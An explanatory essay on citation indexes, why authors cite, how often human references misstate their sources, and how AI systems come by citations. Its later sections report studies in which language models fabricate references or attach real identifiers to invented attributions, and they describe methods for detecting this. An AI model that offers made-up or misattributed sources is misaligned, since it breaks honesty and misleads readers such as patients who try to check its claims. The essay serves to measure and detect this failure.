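# Author-created citations as evidence for checking the claims of AI systems

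## What is a citation index, and why was it built on links that authors make?

A citation index is a list that shows, for each work, the later works that refer to it. American lawyers have used one since 1873 to check whether a court decision still stands. In 1955 Eugene Garfield, a specialist in scientific documentation, proposed one for science, and the indexes that followed now hold billions of links between research papers. Authors made those links for their own reasons when they wrote their reference lists. The links may also help someone judge a claim from an AI system and the source given for it.

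Suppose that a person with a painful knee asks an AI system about a certain injection. The system answers that the injection eases the pain for six months, and it cites a journal article. What is that citation worth? Researchers stage this situation on purpose. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned seventy recommendations from the guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons into prompts and asked ChatGPT-5 for references, because earlier models had often invented references or misattributed them. For the person with the knee, the matter comes down to five questions:

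1. Does the article exist?
2. Does its content bear out the statement?
3. Did the AI system rely on it when it produced the statement?
4. Have other authors read the article the same way?
5. Is the statement true?

A citation is fabricated if the article does not exist, and it is a miscitation if the article is real but does not support the statement. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on health information for patients, reports both faults and warns that they give an answer false legitimacy, which misleads the very patients who try to check it. A citation is faithful if the system actually relied on the source, which is harder to check because the reader sees only the finished text.

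Where a statement came from, its provenance, is easy to confuse with whether the cited source supports it. Suppose the AI system took the six-month figure from a clinic's advertisement and found the journal article afterwards. The statement's provenance is the advertisement, but the article may still support it, because support depends on whether the content of the source bears out the sentence that cites it. Even if the article does support the statement, the injection may be useless if the trial was too small or badly run.

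### From reference lists to an index

Four imaginary papers on the injection show how an index works. Paper A, from 2010, describes a small trial whose patients reported six months of relief. Paper B is an overview of knee treatments that recommends the injection and cites A. Paper C describes a larger trial that found no relief, and it cites A and B. Paper D is a review that cites A and C. To make the index, a clerk writes one card for each reference, giving the citing paper and the cited paper. This makes five cards: B to A, C to A, C to B, D to A, and D to C. The clerk then sorts the cards by cited paper, and the stack for each cited paper becomes its entry.

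| Paper | Year | Refers to (its reference list) | Receives citations from (its index entry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | none of the four | B, C, D |
| B | 2013 | A | C |
| C | 2016 | A, B | D |
| D | 2019 | A, C | none yet |

The sorting adds no information, since both columns hold the same five links, but it changes what a reader can find. Paper A's reference list leads only to older work, because nothing printed in 2010 could mention a 2016 trial. The index entry for A leads directly to that trial. The entry doesn't show that C contradicts A, so the reader has to open C to learn that.

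The two columns also show the difference between a reference and a citation. In *A unique and innovative tool for navigating the research literature*, an essay on the website of Clarivate, which now owns his index, Garfield adopts a convention from the historian of science Derek Price. If one paper has a footnote describing another, the first contains a reference to the second, and the second has a citation from the first. These links form a network called a citation graph, with papers as points and references as arrows. The graph can be written as a square table R, in which R(i, j) is 1 if paper i refers to paper j and 0 otherwise. Row i is the reference list of paper i. Column j is the index entry of paper j, and it is always empty when the paper is new. The sum of the column is the paper's citation count, which is 3 for A and 0 for D.

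### Shepard's Citations and the army of indexers

The legal index is older because lawyers urgently needed it. An American court must follow its own precedents and those of higher courts, so a lawyer who relies on an old decision has to know how later judges treated it. Weinstock (1971) explains in *Citation Indexes* that the lawyer looks the case up in Shepard's Citations, which lists every later case that cites it, with a letter code where a later court affirmed, questioned or overruled it.

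Garfield came to citation indexing through a Johns Hopkins University project in the early 1950s that studied how to index medical literature. Chauncey Leake, who chaired the project's supervising committee of consultants, suggested looking at review articles. Garfield noticed that nearly every sentence in a review rests on a reference to an earlier work, so the sentence can serve as an index entry for that work. He still lacked a format for the index. In 1953 a Colorado newspaper reported on a symposium held by the project, and William Adair, a former vice president of the Shepard's firm, read the article and wrote in to recommend the firm's method. Two years later Garfield (1955) set out a plan for a citation index for science in *Citation Indexes for Science*.

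The usual tool of the time was the subject index, in which a trained reader assigns each paper to one or more headings. Weinstock lists its problems after the Second World War. Papers waited six months to several years for an indexer, two indexers often chose different headings for the same document, and new ideas did not yet have agreed names. One paper on seasonal variations in birth was indexed under "Periodicity", where hardly anyone interested in the topic would look.

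Garfield's deeper complaint was that no indexer can foresee what a later reader will want from a paper. He had been building a machine to copy print letter by letter. The Radio Corporation of America had developed a reading aid for the blind that turned printed letters into sounds, and Garfield wanted to know whether anyone had thought of using it to copy print. He came across a reference to the device in the last paragraph of an article on information theory. A subject indexer would have had no reason to file that article under aids for the blind, and an index detailed enough to cover every such paragraph would need "an army of indexers" to read everything.

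Garfield answered that the army already existed, because each time an author makes a reference, he indexes the earlier work from his own point of view as someone who works on the problem. The author also takes care of changes in vocabulary, since anyone who refers to a paper forty or fifty years old has already translated its terms. Garfield tried the idea out on a single famous paper, Hans Selye's on the general adaptation syndrome. The labour was also cheap. He thought that relatively unskilled staff could do most of the card sorting described above, using three-by-five-inch cards, with a professional on hand for problems such as "ibid." The cards had room for the citing article, the cited article and the kind of document the citing article was, but not for whether the citing author agreed with the cited work.

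I think the argument is strong on one point and weaker on another.

A reference is good evidence of relevance, because somebody who knew the field saw a connection. It gives less reason to trust the author's judgement of the earlier work, and Garfield wrote that indexing by authors has "its advantages as well as its disadvantages". A citation index also depends on authors making the reference. If the writer on information theory had not cited the reading aid, no citation index could have led Garfield to the article.

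### The first purpose, and the turn to counting

Garfield proposed the index partly so that scholars could check a paper before relying on it, by looking up everyone who had cited or criticised it. The 1955 article opens with a quotation about writers who cite disputed data, and about students who believe them because the criticism is buried in some journal. If the index did nothing except reduce the citation of poor data, he wrote, it "would be well worth the effort required to compile it". An earlier version, Garfield (1954), in *Association-of-Ideas Techniques in Documentation*, begins with the weaknesses of subject indexes, which still take up most of the published article. But checking is the purpose he put first in print, and it is the one that matters to the person with the painful knee, who has been handed paper A and has never heard of paper C. The index makes that check practical,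 although somebody still has to read the citing papers.

Little happened until 1958, when the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to ask what had become of the idea and suggested a government grant. According to Weinstock, a programme with the National Institutes of Health began in 1961 to produce an index for genetics alone. Garfield found that nobody could define the limits of genetics, so his company, the Institute for Scientific Information, indexed science broadly and extracted the genetics from it. The first Science Citation Index came out in 1963 in five volumes, with 1.4 million citations from the 1961 issues of 613 journals. The edition for 1969 had 4 million.

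Once the links were in a computer, people could count them as easily as look them up. In 1955 Garfield had used the phrase "impact factor" for the influence of a single article, which a historian might want to measure. The later Journal Impact Factor is an average for a whole journal, the number of citations its recent articles receive in a year divided by the number of those articles. Google's PageRank applied a related idea to links between web pages. Universities and funders took citation figures as a sign of quality. In *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information*, Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado (2026) trace the reaction, from the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment of 2012 to a European reform coalition ten years later. A count also leaves out whether a citing paper supports the one it cites. Among the four papers, Paper A has three citations, and one of them comes from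 the trial that failed to find its effect.

### The indexes today

According to Clarivate, the Science Citation Index expanded to cover the social sciences and humanities, extended its coverage back to 1900, and went online in 1997 as the Web of Science. Its editors still select journals, now by 28 criteria. Scopus, from the publisher Elsevier, is also selective. Google Scholar, which started in 2004, instead uses software to collect academic documents of all kinds from the web, which gives it wider coverage but, according to *OpenAlex* (2025), less control over quality. OpenAlex, a free index that the nonprofit OurResearch launched in 2022, merges open sources and leaves the filtering to its users. Semantic Scholar is a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI. Crossref is a registry where publishers record new works under a permanent identifier, the DOI, often along with their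 reference lists.

The sizes of citation indexes are hard to compare because their operators count different things. Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection* gives a total for cited references, including references to works outside the collection. Crossref's status page (2026) gives the number of links between registered works. OpenAlex (2026) reached its present size by adding 192 million works from repositories and DataCite, a registry used largely for research data, but its figure for links is older and comes from OpenAlex's *2024 in Review*. *Semantic Scholar API* gives rounded, undated totals. *Google Scholar to Overshadow Them All* (2018) gives an outside estimate of Google Scholar's size, but it is now badly out of date.

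| Index | Works | Links | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science Core Collection | over 101 million | over 2.6 billion | 2026 |
| Crossref | 186 million | 2.03 billion | July 2026 |
| OpenAlex | 477 million | 2.5 billion | January 2026 (works), 2024 (links) |
| Semantic Scholar | 214 million | 2.49 billion | undated |
| Google Scholar | about 389 million | no figure | 2018 |

For somebody checking a claim, the gaps in an index matter more than the totals. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado report that about 95 per cent of the articles in the Web of Science and Scopus are in English, against 68 per cent in OpenAlex. But OpenAlex's broader coverage also brings in predatory journals, which take fees and skimp on review. It included 36.5 per cent of a sample of 400 journals from a list of such titles. In a test on 259 articles, it also missed about a quarter of the references, though that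 test predates the rebuilding of its system in late 2025. Missing references are not spread evenly. Zhou, Liang and Acuna (2026), in *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata*, found that 57 per cent of articles from the Global South that fall below the median in prestige and journal impact had no references in the open data. If paper C were one of those, the entry for paper A would lack the link the reader most needs. An entry without criticism is therefore weak evidence that nobody has criticised the paper.

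Software now also does much of the clerk's work. Crossref (2026) explained in May that publishers supply nearly half of its links, and its own matching program creates the rest by finding the DOIs for references that came without them. The author still chooses which work to cite, but for these matched references, the program determines whether the link leads to the right one. Close to half of all Crossref records have no references, or have references with too little detail to match.

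### How an AI system comes by a citation

Citations in an AI system's answer originate differently from these links, in one of three ways. A language model may recall a reference from its training, producing an author, title and year without consulting a document. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, calls this parametric attribution and found only 25 papers on it, most of which tested what existing models do unaided. Alternatively, the system may search first, place the retrieved pages in the model's input, and have the model cite sources as it writes. Or it may write the answer first and attach sources afterwards, which takes a second stage and more computing, as *C²-Cite* (2026) notes. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. They found a consistent trade-off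 between how much of an answer carries citations and how often the citations are correct, and in both methods the quality depended mainly on retrieval. A recalled citation may name a work that never existed. A retrieved page does exist, but the model may misreport it, and a source attached afterwards can support a sentence that was written without it.

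## What does an author's reference attest?

People, too, add sources to sentences they have already written, and a citation index doesn't show when they have done so. Garfield ran into this problem in his trial with Hans Selye's 1946 paper, which described a common pattern in the body's response to many kinds of stress. He checked the bibliographies of more than 500 later articles from five years of the same journal and found 23 articles that referred to Selye. This worked well as a way of finding articles, since the standard medical index of the time included all 23 but listed none of them under "Adaptation".

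Many of the 23 references to Selye's paper were so general that a reader would learn little or nothing about it from them, and several articles listed the paper without mentioning it in the text. In a draft from the year before, Garfield had called many of the references "absolutely unnecessary" and likened the unmentioned ones to the "ghost references" that two other bibliographers had noticed. One author wrote that some adrenal changes in patients with an overactive thyroid were probably signs of a chronic alarm reaction, and cited Selye after the sentence. A reader can infer that this author connected thyroid disease with Selye's theory, but not whether Selye had found anything about thyroid disease. A few references were more useful. One author noted that Selye "also reported" a fall in metabolic rate after severe physical stress, which is a specific finding that a reader can look for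 in the paper.

By 1964, when he was considering whether a machine could supply missing references, Garfield had listed fifteen reasons why authors cite. They pay homage to pioneers and give credit to their peers. They identify a method, suggest background reading, announce forthcoming work, point to papers that are hard to find, and name the publication where an idea or a term such as Hodgkin's disease first appeared. They substantiate claims and authenticate data. They also correct their own work, correct or criticise other people's, disclaim ideas, and dispute who was first. Only substantiating a claim and authenticating data clearly commit the author to the view that the cited work is right. Five of the fifteen reasons involve finding fault, and a bare index entry doesn't show whether a reference was made for one of them.

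Authors also disagree about how many references a text needs. Garfield gave twelve students a paper published without references and asked them to supply the bibliography. One student listed 12 references and another listed 75.

### Debt or persuasion

Sociologists have tried to find one main motive behind lists like Garfield's, and Nicolaisen reviews the two main attempts in *Citation Analysis*. In the older account, a reference acknowledges an intellectual debt. Norman Kaplan argued in 1965 that professors pass footnoting down to their students, and that the practice reaffirms the norms of science that Robert Merton had described. Under those norms, a scientist gives a discovery away by publishing it and receives recognition in return, so anyone who uses the discovery owes its author an open acknowledgement, which peer reviewers help to enforce. Clarivate still calls the links in its databases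 "intellectual transactions". If this account is right, a reader can infer from a bare link that the citing author used the earlier work and found it valuable.

Gilbert proposed the rival account in 1977. He argued that authors cite papers their readers already regard as important and correct, and that they may cite a respected paper for its "reflected glory" even if it has little to do with their own. Bruno Latour went further and suggested that many references could be misquoted, or irrelevant and included only for display. On this account, a reference mainly shows that the cited paper is respected by the people the author wants to convince.

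Michael and Barbara MacRoberts tested the first account, which implies that authors' reference lists should name the works that influenced them. They read 15 papers in the history of genetics, a subject they knew, and worked out which earlier work each paper drew on. They estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references. The papers contained 216, or 30 per cent, and the most complete of them covered only 64 per cent of its influences. The estimate depends on the MacRobertses' judgement of what influenced somebody else. But even if they counted twice as many influences as there were, the papers still left out four in ten.

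Defenders of citation analysis mostly conceded the point about individual papers. Henry Small replied that nobody should treat one paper's reference list as a complete set of influences, and that the real issue is whether references work as a statistical indicator in the aggregate. Nederhof and Van Raan thought that a large enough sample would still show valid patterns even if each paper's citations were largely arbitrary. That may justify counting citations across thousands of papers, but it doesn't help the person with the painful knee, who has one citing paper and wants to know how strong its reference is as evidence.

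The MacRobertses' result weakens her case less than it seems to, though. They measured influences that authors had left uncited, and an omitted reference is no evidence that the references an author did make are dishonest. Their 30 per cent figure is a reason not to conclude that an author ignored a work merely because the reference list lacks it.

The persuasion account has problems of its own. Howard White splits it into the claim that authors cite famous names to persuade readers and the claim that they distort what they cite. Studies have not supported the claim about names. Moed and Garfield reasoned that authors with short reference lists keep the references that matter most to them, so they compared short and long lists in four fields of science and engineering. The share of authoritative papers fell as the lists got shorter. White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation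 and, if anything, slightly prefer lesser-known names.

Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa to rate seven possible motives for each of 900 references in their recent articles. Persuasiveness was the most common motive and giving credit the least important. But White suspects that the researchers took "persuasiveness" to mean helping to build a case, which is legitimate. Somebody who builds a case from sources that support it persuades her readers and credits those sources at the same time. About 70 per cent of the references had more than one motive.

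So for most references, both accounts can be true. They conflict over distortion, and none of these tests settles that question, because doing so requires comparing the citing sentence with the source.

### How many references carry weight

In a 1975 study, Moravcsik and Murugesan classified all 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics, published in *Physical Review* between 1968 and 1972, by the role each reference played in the article. They judged 41 per cent to be perfunctory, meaning that the article did not need them, and 14 per cent to be negative. Chubin and Moitra soon classified the references in other physics articles with their own scheme. Cano later used Moravcsik and Murugesan's scheme but asked engineers to classify their own references. Nicolaisen gives the results, along with the share of negative references in Brooks's survey.

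| Study | Material | Who judged | Not essential | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravcsik and Murugesan | 30 physics articles | the researchers | 41% | 14% |
| Chubin and Moitra | 43 physics articles | the researchers | 20% | 5% |
| Cano | 42 engineering articles | the citing authors | 26% | 2% |
| Brooks | 900 references by 26 researchers | the citing authors | no figure | 2% |

The figures vary too much to apply to another field. Some of the variation must come from the classification schemes and who applied them, and some is probably real. Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978), in *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, tested whether their classification was reproducible and then found differences between specialties and between regions of the world.

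Chubin and Moitra objected that no classification of texts can recover an author's motives, and Nicolaisen adds that authors are partly unaware of their own motives. This is a minor problem for someone checking a claim, because a criticism of paper A is useful whatever the critic's motive. A more serious problem is that between a fifth and two fifths of the references in these samples were dispensable, so a link alone may reflect only a slight connection between two papers.

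### How often the source fails to support the sentence

Medical researchers have checked references against their sources since the 1980s. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with an earlier warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility". Researchers call a miscitation a quotation error and usually grade it as major or minor. In a major error, the source does not support the statement at all. In an early study from 1985, De Lacey and colleagues found authors who claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor error, the source still roughly supports the statement, as when one author wrote of "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

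*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4 per cent of references contained an error and 11.9 per cent a major one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) brought the total to 46 studies with 32,074 quotations and found both rates to be a third lower.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
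|---|---|---|
| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| Main unit of counting | references | quotations |
| All errors | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |

The difference comes from the unit of counting, not from authors becoming more careful. An author may quote the same reference several times, on average 1.56 times in the studies that reported the number. The 2015 analysis mostly divided the errors by the number of references. For the update, Baethge and Jergas divided by the number of quotations, which they estimated for 22 studies that had not given it. When they applied the new method to the original 28 studies, the rate fell from 25.4 to 17.0 per cent.

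A typical article has about six major errors by either measure. At a major-error rate of 11.9 per cent, about six of its 50 references are completely wrong. Those references account for 78 quotations, and 8.0 per cent of 78 is also about six. Baethge and Jergas also looked directly for a trend over the four decades and found none.

Error rates in individual studies vary widely around the averages. In the 2015 analysis, total error rates ranged from 6.7 to 83 per cent. According to the update, a new study could plausibly find a total rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent and a major-error rate from 2 to 26 per cent. Some of this variation comes from the checkers' judgement. Agreement between two checkers is usually good, with an average kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But in one study that reported minor errors separately, kappa for those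 was only 0.26, so the major-error rate is safer to use.

A journal's prestige is little help to a reader, since Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for journals with a higher impact factor to have fewer errors. The mistakes are not mostly trivial, either. In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge rated 21 per cent of the wrong quotations as highly important to the paper's message and only 5 per cent as negligible.

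Both meta-analyses cover only medicine. The closest comparisons from other fields concern a reference's bibliographic details, which can be wrong even when the source supports the sentence. Moed and Vriens examined about 25,000 articles that cited papers from five scientific journals, and found a discrepancy in the title, author or page number in almost 10 per cent of the citations. Broadus studied a 1975 sociobiology textbook that had one word wrong in an article's title. Of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the article, 23 per cent repeated the error. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* describes a faulty psychology reference that was copied unchanged into 21 other papers. An author who copies a reference from someone else's list may never have opened the source.

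### What copied misprints show about reading

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to measure such copying by looking at misprints in the roughly 4,300 citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. They found misprints in 196 of the citations, but only 45 different ones, including a wrong page number that appeared 78 times.

Coincidence is unlikely to explain the 78 identical misprints. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of accidentally repeating someone else's misprint in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000. That is too low, because there are only 36 ways to get one digit of a four-digit number wrong. Their conclusion still holds, because if all 36 errors were equally likely, each would appear only five or six times among 196 misprints.

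Of the 196 authors whose citations contained a misprint, 151 repeated one that somebody else had already made, so they must have copied it. The other 45 may have consulted the original. If authors with misprints are typical, at most 45 in 196 citing authors, or roughly 23 per cent, consulted the original.

Some of those 45 may have copied the reference too and added a new misprint of their own, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model that allows for this. Each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper. With probability r, the author consults the original. Otherwise the author copies the entry as it stands, along with any misprint in it. In either case the author makes a new misprint with probability m. After N citations, there should be about D = mN distinct misprints. The total number of misprints, T, is larger because copying multiplies the old ones. Each new citation contains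 a misprint with probability

m + (1 − r)(1 − m) × T/N,

where the first term is a fresh slip and the second is a copied one. Once the share T/N has settled down, it must equal this probability. Solving for r gives

r = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D).

With D = 45, T = 196 and N = 4,300, r is 0.22. If the share has not yet settled, a longer calculation gives 0.17. They therefore conclude that only about 20 per cent of citing authors had read the paper.

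The argument is weak where it infers reading from r. Simkin and Roychowdhury count as a "reader" anyone who consulted the original, or a reliable database, when compiling the reference list. This definition includes someone who took the details from a database and never opened the paper, but excludes someone who studied the paper closely and later copied the reference from a colleague's list. Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science* raises the second case, and its author reports often reading a paper one day and looking up its bibliographic details elsewhere on another.

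Simkin and Roychowdhury anticipated this objection. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took almost as much effort as typing it from the original, so people who had the paper had little reason to copy. They added that an author who found the paper through a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the mistake. This is a fair answer for an author who has the paper at hand, but a much weaker one for a physicist who read a celebrated paper years earlier and now needs its page number.

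The newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003) reports that a physicist who had studied citation statistics put the share of citing authors who have read the paper at 50 per cent. This is compatible with the 20 per cent figure. If 20 per cent of citing authors consult the original and three in eight of the others have read it at some time, half of them have read it. In a mailing-list post also titled *Read before you cite!*, Stegmann (2002) allowed that the conclusion might well be true but thought that some of the equations needed changing. The misprints are strong evidence that authors copy references from one another, but they are a poor guide to how many have read the paper.

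Errors of meaning are harder to explain as slips. *Case study in major quotation errors* examined citations of a commentary that criticised the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale, a checklist for judging the quality of observational studies. In a random sample of 100 papers that cited the commentary, 96 were systematic reviews, and 94 of those (98 per cent) presented it as supporting the use of the scale. A careful reader can easily get a page number wrong, but would hardly mistake a criticism for an endorsement. However, this percentage should not be generalised to all references. Jergas and Baethge excluded studies of a single cited paper from their main estimate, since researchers may choose such a paper precisely because people misquote it. The results of such studies also differ widely. In one, 53 of 150 references to an article on hand surgery contained major errors, and in another, 14 of 121 references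 to an article on primary care contained any error at all.

An author can make this mistake without meaning to deceive. In Small Pond Science's *How often are you cited correctly?* (2018), a researcher admits to feeling completely sure of a citation at the time while relying only on memory. He often knows that a particular person had a finding, then looks for a paper to cite for it. An AI system that writes an answer first and attaches sources afterwards works in the same order.

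### A human baseline for AI citations

To judge whether an AI system cites worse than people do, an evaluator can start from the rate of major errors in medical journals, which is about 8 per cent of quotations or 12 per cent of references. The right figure depends on what she counts. If she checks every cited statement in an answer, the comparable figure is the 8 per cent.

Fabricated references should be counted separately from miscitations. Jergas and Baethge excluded references that nobody could trace, so their miscitation rate covers only sources that were found. Suppose an AI system gives 100 references, each attached to one statement. Ten of the works do not exist, and 8 of the other 90 fail to support the statement. The miscitation rate is 8 in 90, or about 9 per cent, which is close to the rate for human authors. The ten fabricated references are a different fault. Counting them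 as miscitations would raise the rate to 18 per cent and make the system look twice as bad at representing its sources as it is.

The evaluator also has to distinguish an invented work from a real one cited with a mistake. *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals*, a review of earlier studies, found a median error rate of 38 per cent for the bibliographic details of references written by people. A test that treated every wrong page number as a fabrication would therefore misclassify many real references in medical journals.

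Many of the medical studies count it as an error when an author cites a review for a result from the original trial, and Baethge and Jergas put the rate of such references at 5.3 per cent. The same rule should apply when an AI system cites a web page that summarises the trial.

Even with matching rules, comparing an AI system with the human average can mislead, because human error rates vary so much between studies. An AI system with major errors in 15 per cent of its citations would be well inside the human range. A better test would be to give the same checkers a mix of human and AI citations from one specialty, without telling them which were which.

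We have no comparable baseline for whether the writer relied on the source. The estimates of 20 and 50 per cent concern reading, and the study that produced them rests mainly on one famous physics paper. The figures for miscitation are much firmer, and they are based on quotations from 1984 to 2022, few of which can have come from a chatbot. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate may be among the last largely free of AI's influence. A sample of newer papers would include some supposedly human references that AI systems produced.

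## Can an index show whether the source an AI system cites exists?

An index can usually confirm that a cited work exists, but it can't prove that a work doesn't. Suppose the person with the painful knee searches Google Scholar for the article's title and finds nothing. The AI system may have invented the article, but it may also have garbled the title of a real one, or the index may not cover the journal that published it.

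Researchers who measure fabrication have to tell these cases apart many thousands of times, and a faulty method can badly distort the result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, November 2026) corrected an earlier claim that 17.0 per cent of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. The new figure for the same papers is 0.14 per cent, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012. Most of the difference came from errors in the checking program.

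### The check, step by step

A program has to split a reference into authors, title, year, venue and identifier before it can look it up. İlter's first program read the references from PDF files, where the spaces between words often disappear. It joined identifiers to the text that followed them, then reported that the identifiers did not work. It recovered no references from 16 of the 50 papers. Of the 939 references it labelled as phantoms, İlter could trace 731 to an entry in the authors' source files, and 652 of those led to the work the authors had cited. None was fabricated. Someone checking an AI system's answer can usually avoid most of these errors by copying clean text.

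The program then follows the identifier, if there is one, and compares what it finds with the reference. A working link proves little by itself. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 had to cover more topics than its supplied sources allowed, and it fabricated 34 of its 135 citations. Seven of the 34 had identifiers that did not exist, and the other 27 had real identifiers with invented attributions, such as a "Kwiatkowska et al., 2011" whose number belongs to an unrelated paper on bioinformatics. A reference to a real paper can also contain invented details. İlter found one with the correct identifier for Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A broken identifier is also weak evidence that a source does not exist, since 41 references in the 50 surveys were to real works but had faulty identifiers.

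A checker learns more from a title search, which should cover several indexes because each has gaps. The program measures how closely the cited title resembles the nearest title it finds, and the researcher sets the threshold for a match. A strict threshold flags real references with typing errors as fabricated, while a loose one accepts invented titles that resemble real ones. Eight of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's study were partial matches at this step. One cited a ContrastiveMix paper on spoken language understanding by Lin, Chen and Liu, but the real ContrastiveMix is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about information retrieval.

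İlter calls such a mixture a chimeric reference. Its parts are plausible, and some come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that doesn't exist. Comparing the authors, year and venue with the index record should expose it, but İlter's automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, and a person had to read the entries to find the other seven.

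A checker must also decide how to classify a reference with a real title, the right first author and three invented co-authors. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels a reference fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year conflicts with the record, with some tolerance for variant names and for preprints that journals later published. Under that rule, one invented co-author makes a reference fake. But the reader can still find and open the paper, so it makes more sense to record "exists, with wrong details" as a separate outcome. Some cases will still be unclear. Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a reference whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

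Some real works are in none of the indexes. İlter searched publishers' pages, conference archives and the web, and found 19 scholarly works that the automated queries had missed. Another 79 references were blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar material. Even a wider search can't find a conference handout that nobody put online.

A person checks whatever remains. İlter reviewed 326 references this way, with help from an AI assistant, and judged 13 of them fabricated. Four more stayed unresolved because İlter could neither find the works nor rule out that they exist.

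### What AI models invent from memory

In September 2026, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). They asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference in full, including a DOI or PubMed number. The models had no web search. The researchers looked up every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar and reviewed the near matches by hand.

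Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent named a paper that the search could not find. Another 30.9 per cent named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0 per cent named a real paper without one. In the remaining 1.7 per cent, the model declined to answer. The average is a poor guide to any one system, because the sample runs from small open models to the developers' largest, with release dates from March 2023 to May 2026. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, fabricated 98.4 per cent of its references. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 per cent, but it declined about half the requests, and 21.3 per cent of the references it supplied were fabricated. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3 per cent.

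Even when a model named a real paper, it often got the authors wrong. Among the references with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1 per cent and the year in 95.8 per cent, but the author list was right in only 51.7 per cent. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, in 77.6 and 76.6 per cent of responses. Opus named the right authors for 78.7 per cent of these papers and Sonnet for 28.7 per cent. A reader who searches by title would find the paper whether or not the listed authors were right.

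The test was hard because the prompt demanded a complete reference for one particular gap, and in 50 of the 69 passages the reference that the researchers had removed from the published paper was itself fabricated. For some of those passages there may have been no suitable paper to name. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, set an easier task. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references on each of 1,000 papers, again without search. They could verify 78.3 per cent of the references at the low setting for reasoning effort and 84.8 per cent at the high setting. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4 to 6.8 per cent, and the rest were possible matches. These results are close to those of Topaz and colleagues, who found a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8 per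 cent of GPT-5.5's responses.

An audit from March 2026 shows how much the measured fabrication rate depends on the matching threshold. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and scored each from 0 to 100 against its best match in Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. The title counted for 60 per cent of the score, and the authors and year for 20 per cent each. With a threshold of 80, the fabrication rates ran from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a threshold of 65, they ran from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent.

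The lower figures are probably nearer the truth. Naser used a model with web search to check 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. It also found 8 real references among 75 that Naser had classed as fabricated. Across all ten models, 42 per cent of the references are classed as fabricated under the higher pass mark and 17 per cent under the lower one.

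Naser also found that agreement between models is a good sign that a work exists. Titles given by only one model matched a real work 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent for titles given by two models and 95.6 per cent for those given by three or more. Asking the same model repeatedly also helped. Titles that came up in only one of three attempts matched 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for those that came up at least twice. Naser attributes this to real papers appearing in the training data of many models, while invented ones are more or less random.

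Part of this gap may come from the method. Naser compared titles as strings of text, so if one model garbles a real title, the garbled version is likely to count both as unique to that model and as unmatched. Models are also more likely to agree on famous papers. The confirmed references from the ten models had median citation counts between 359 and about 1,130, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100. An obscure but real trial of a knee injection might well come from only one model. When three models cite the same work, it probably exists, but they may all have learned of it from the same pages, so their agreement adds little support for its claims.

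### What changes when the system can search

Few people now have to rely on a model's memory alone. A system that retrieves documents and then cites from them is much less likely to invent references. In an experiment described in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a set of records, and no model cited anything outside the set more than 1.2 per cent of the time. In the *Paper Pilot* test, fabrications fell to zero out of 168 citations when the system accepted only supplied sources. Instructions also matter. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) found more invalid references in documents whose prompts set stricter citation requirements, though they had only 36 documents.

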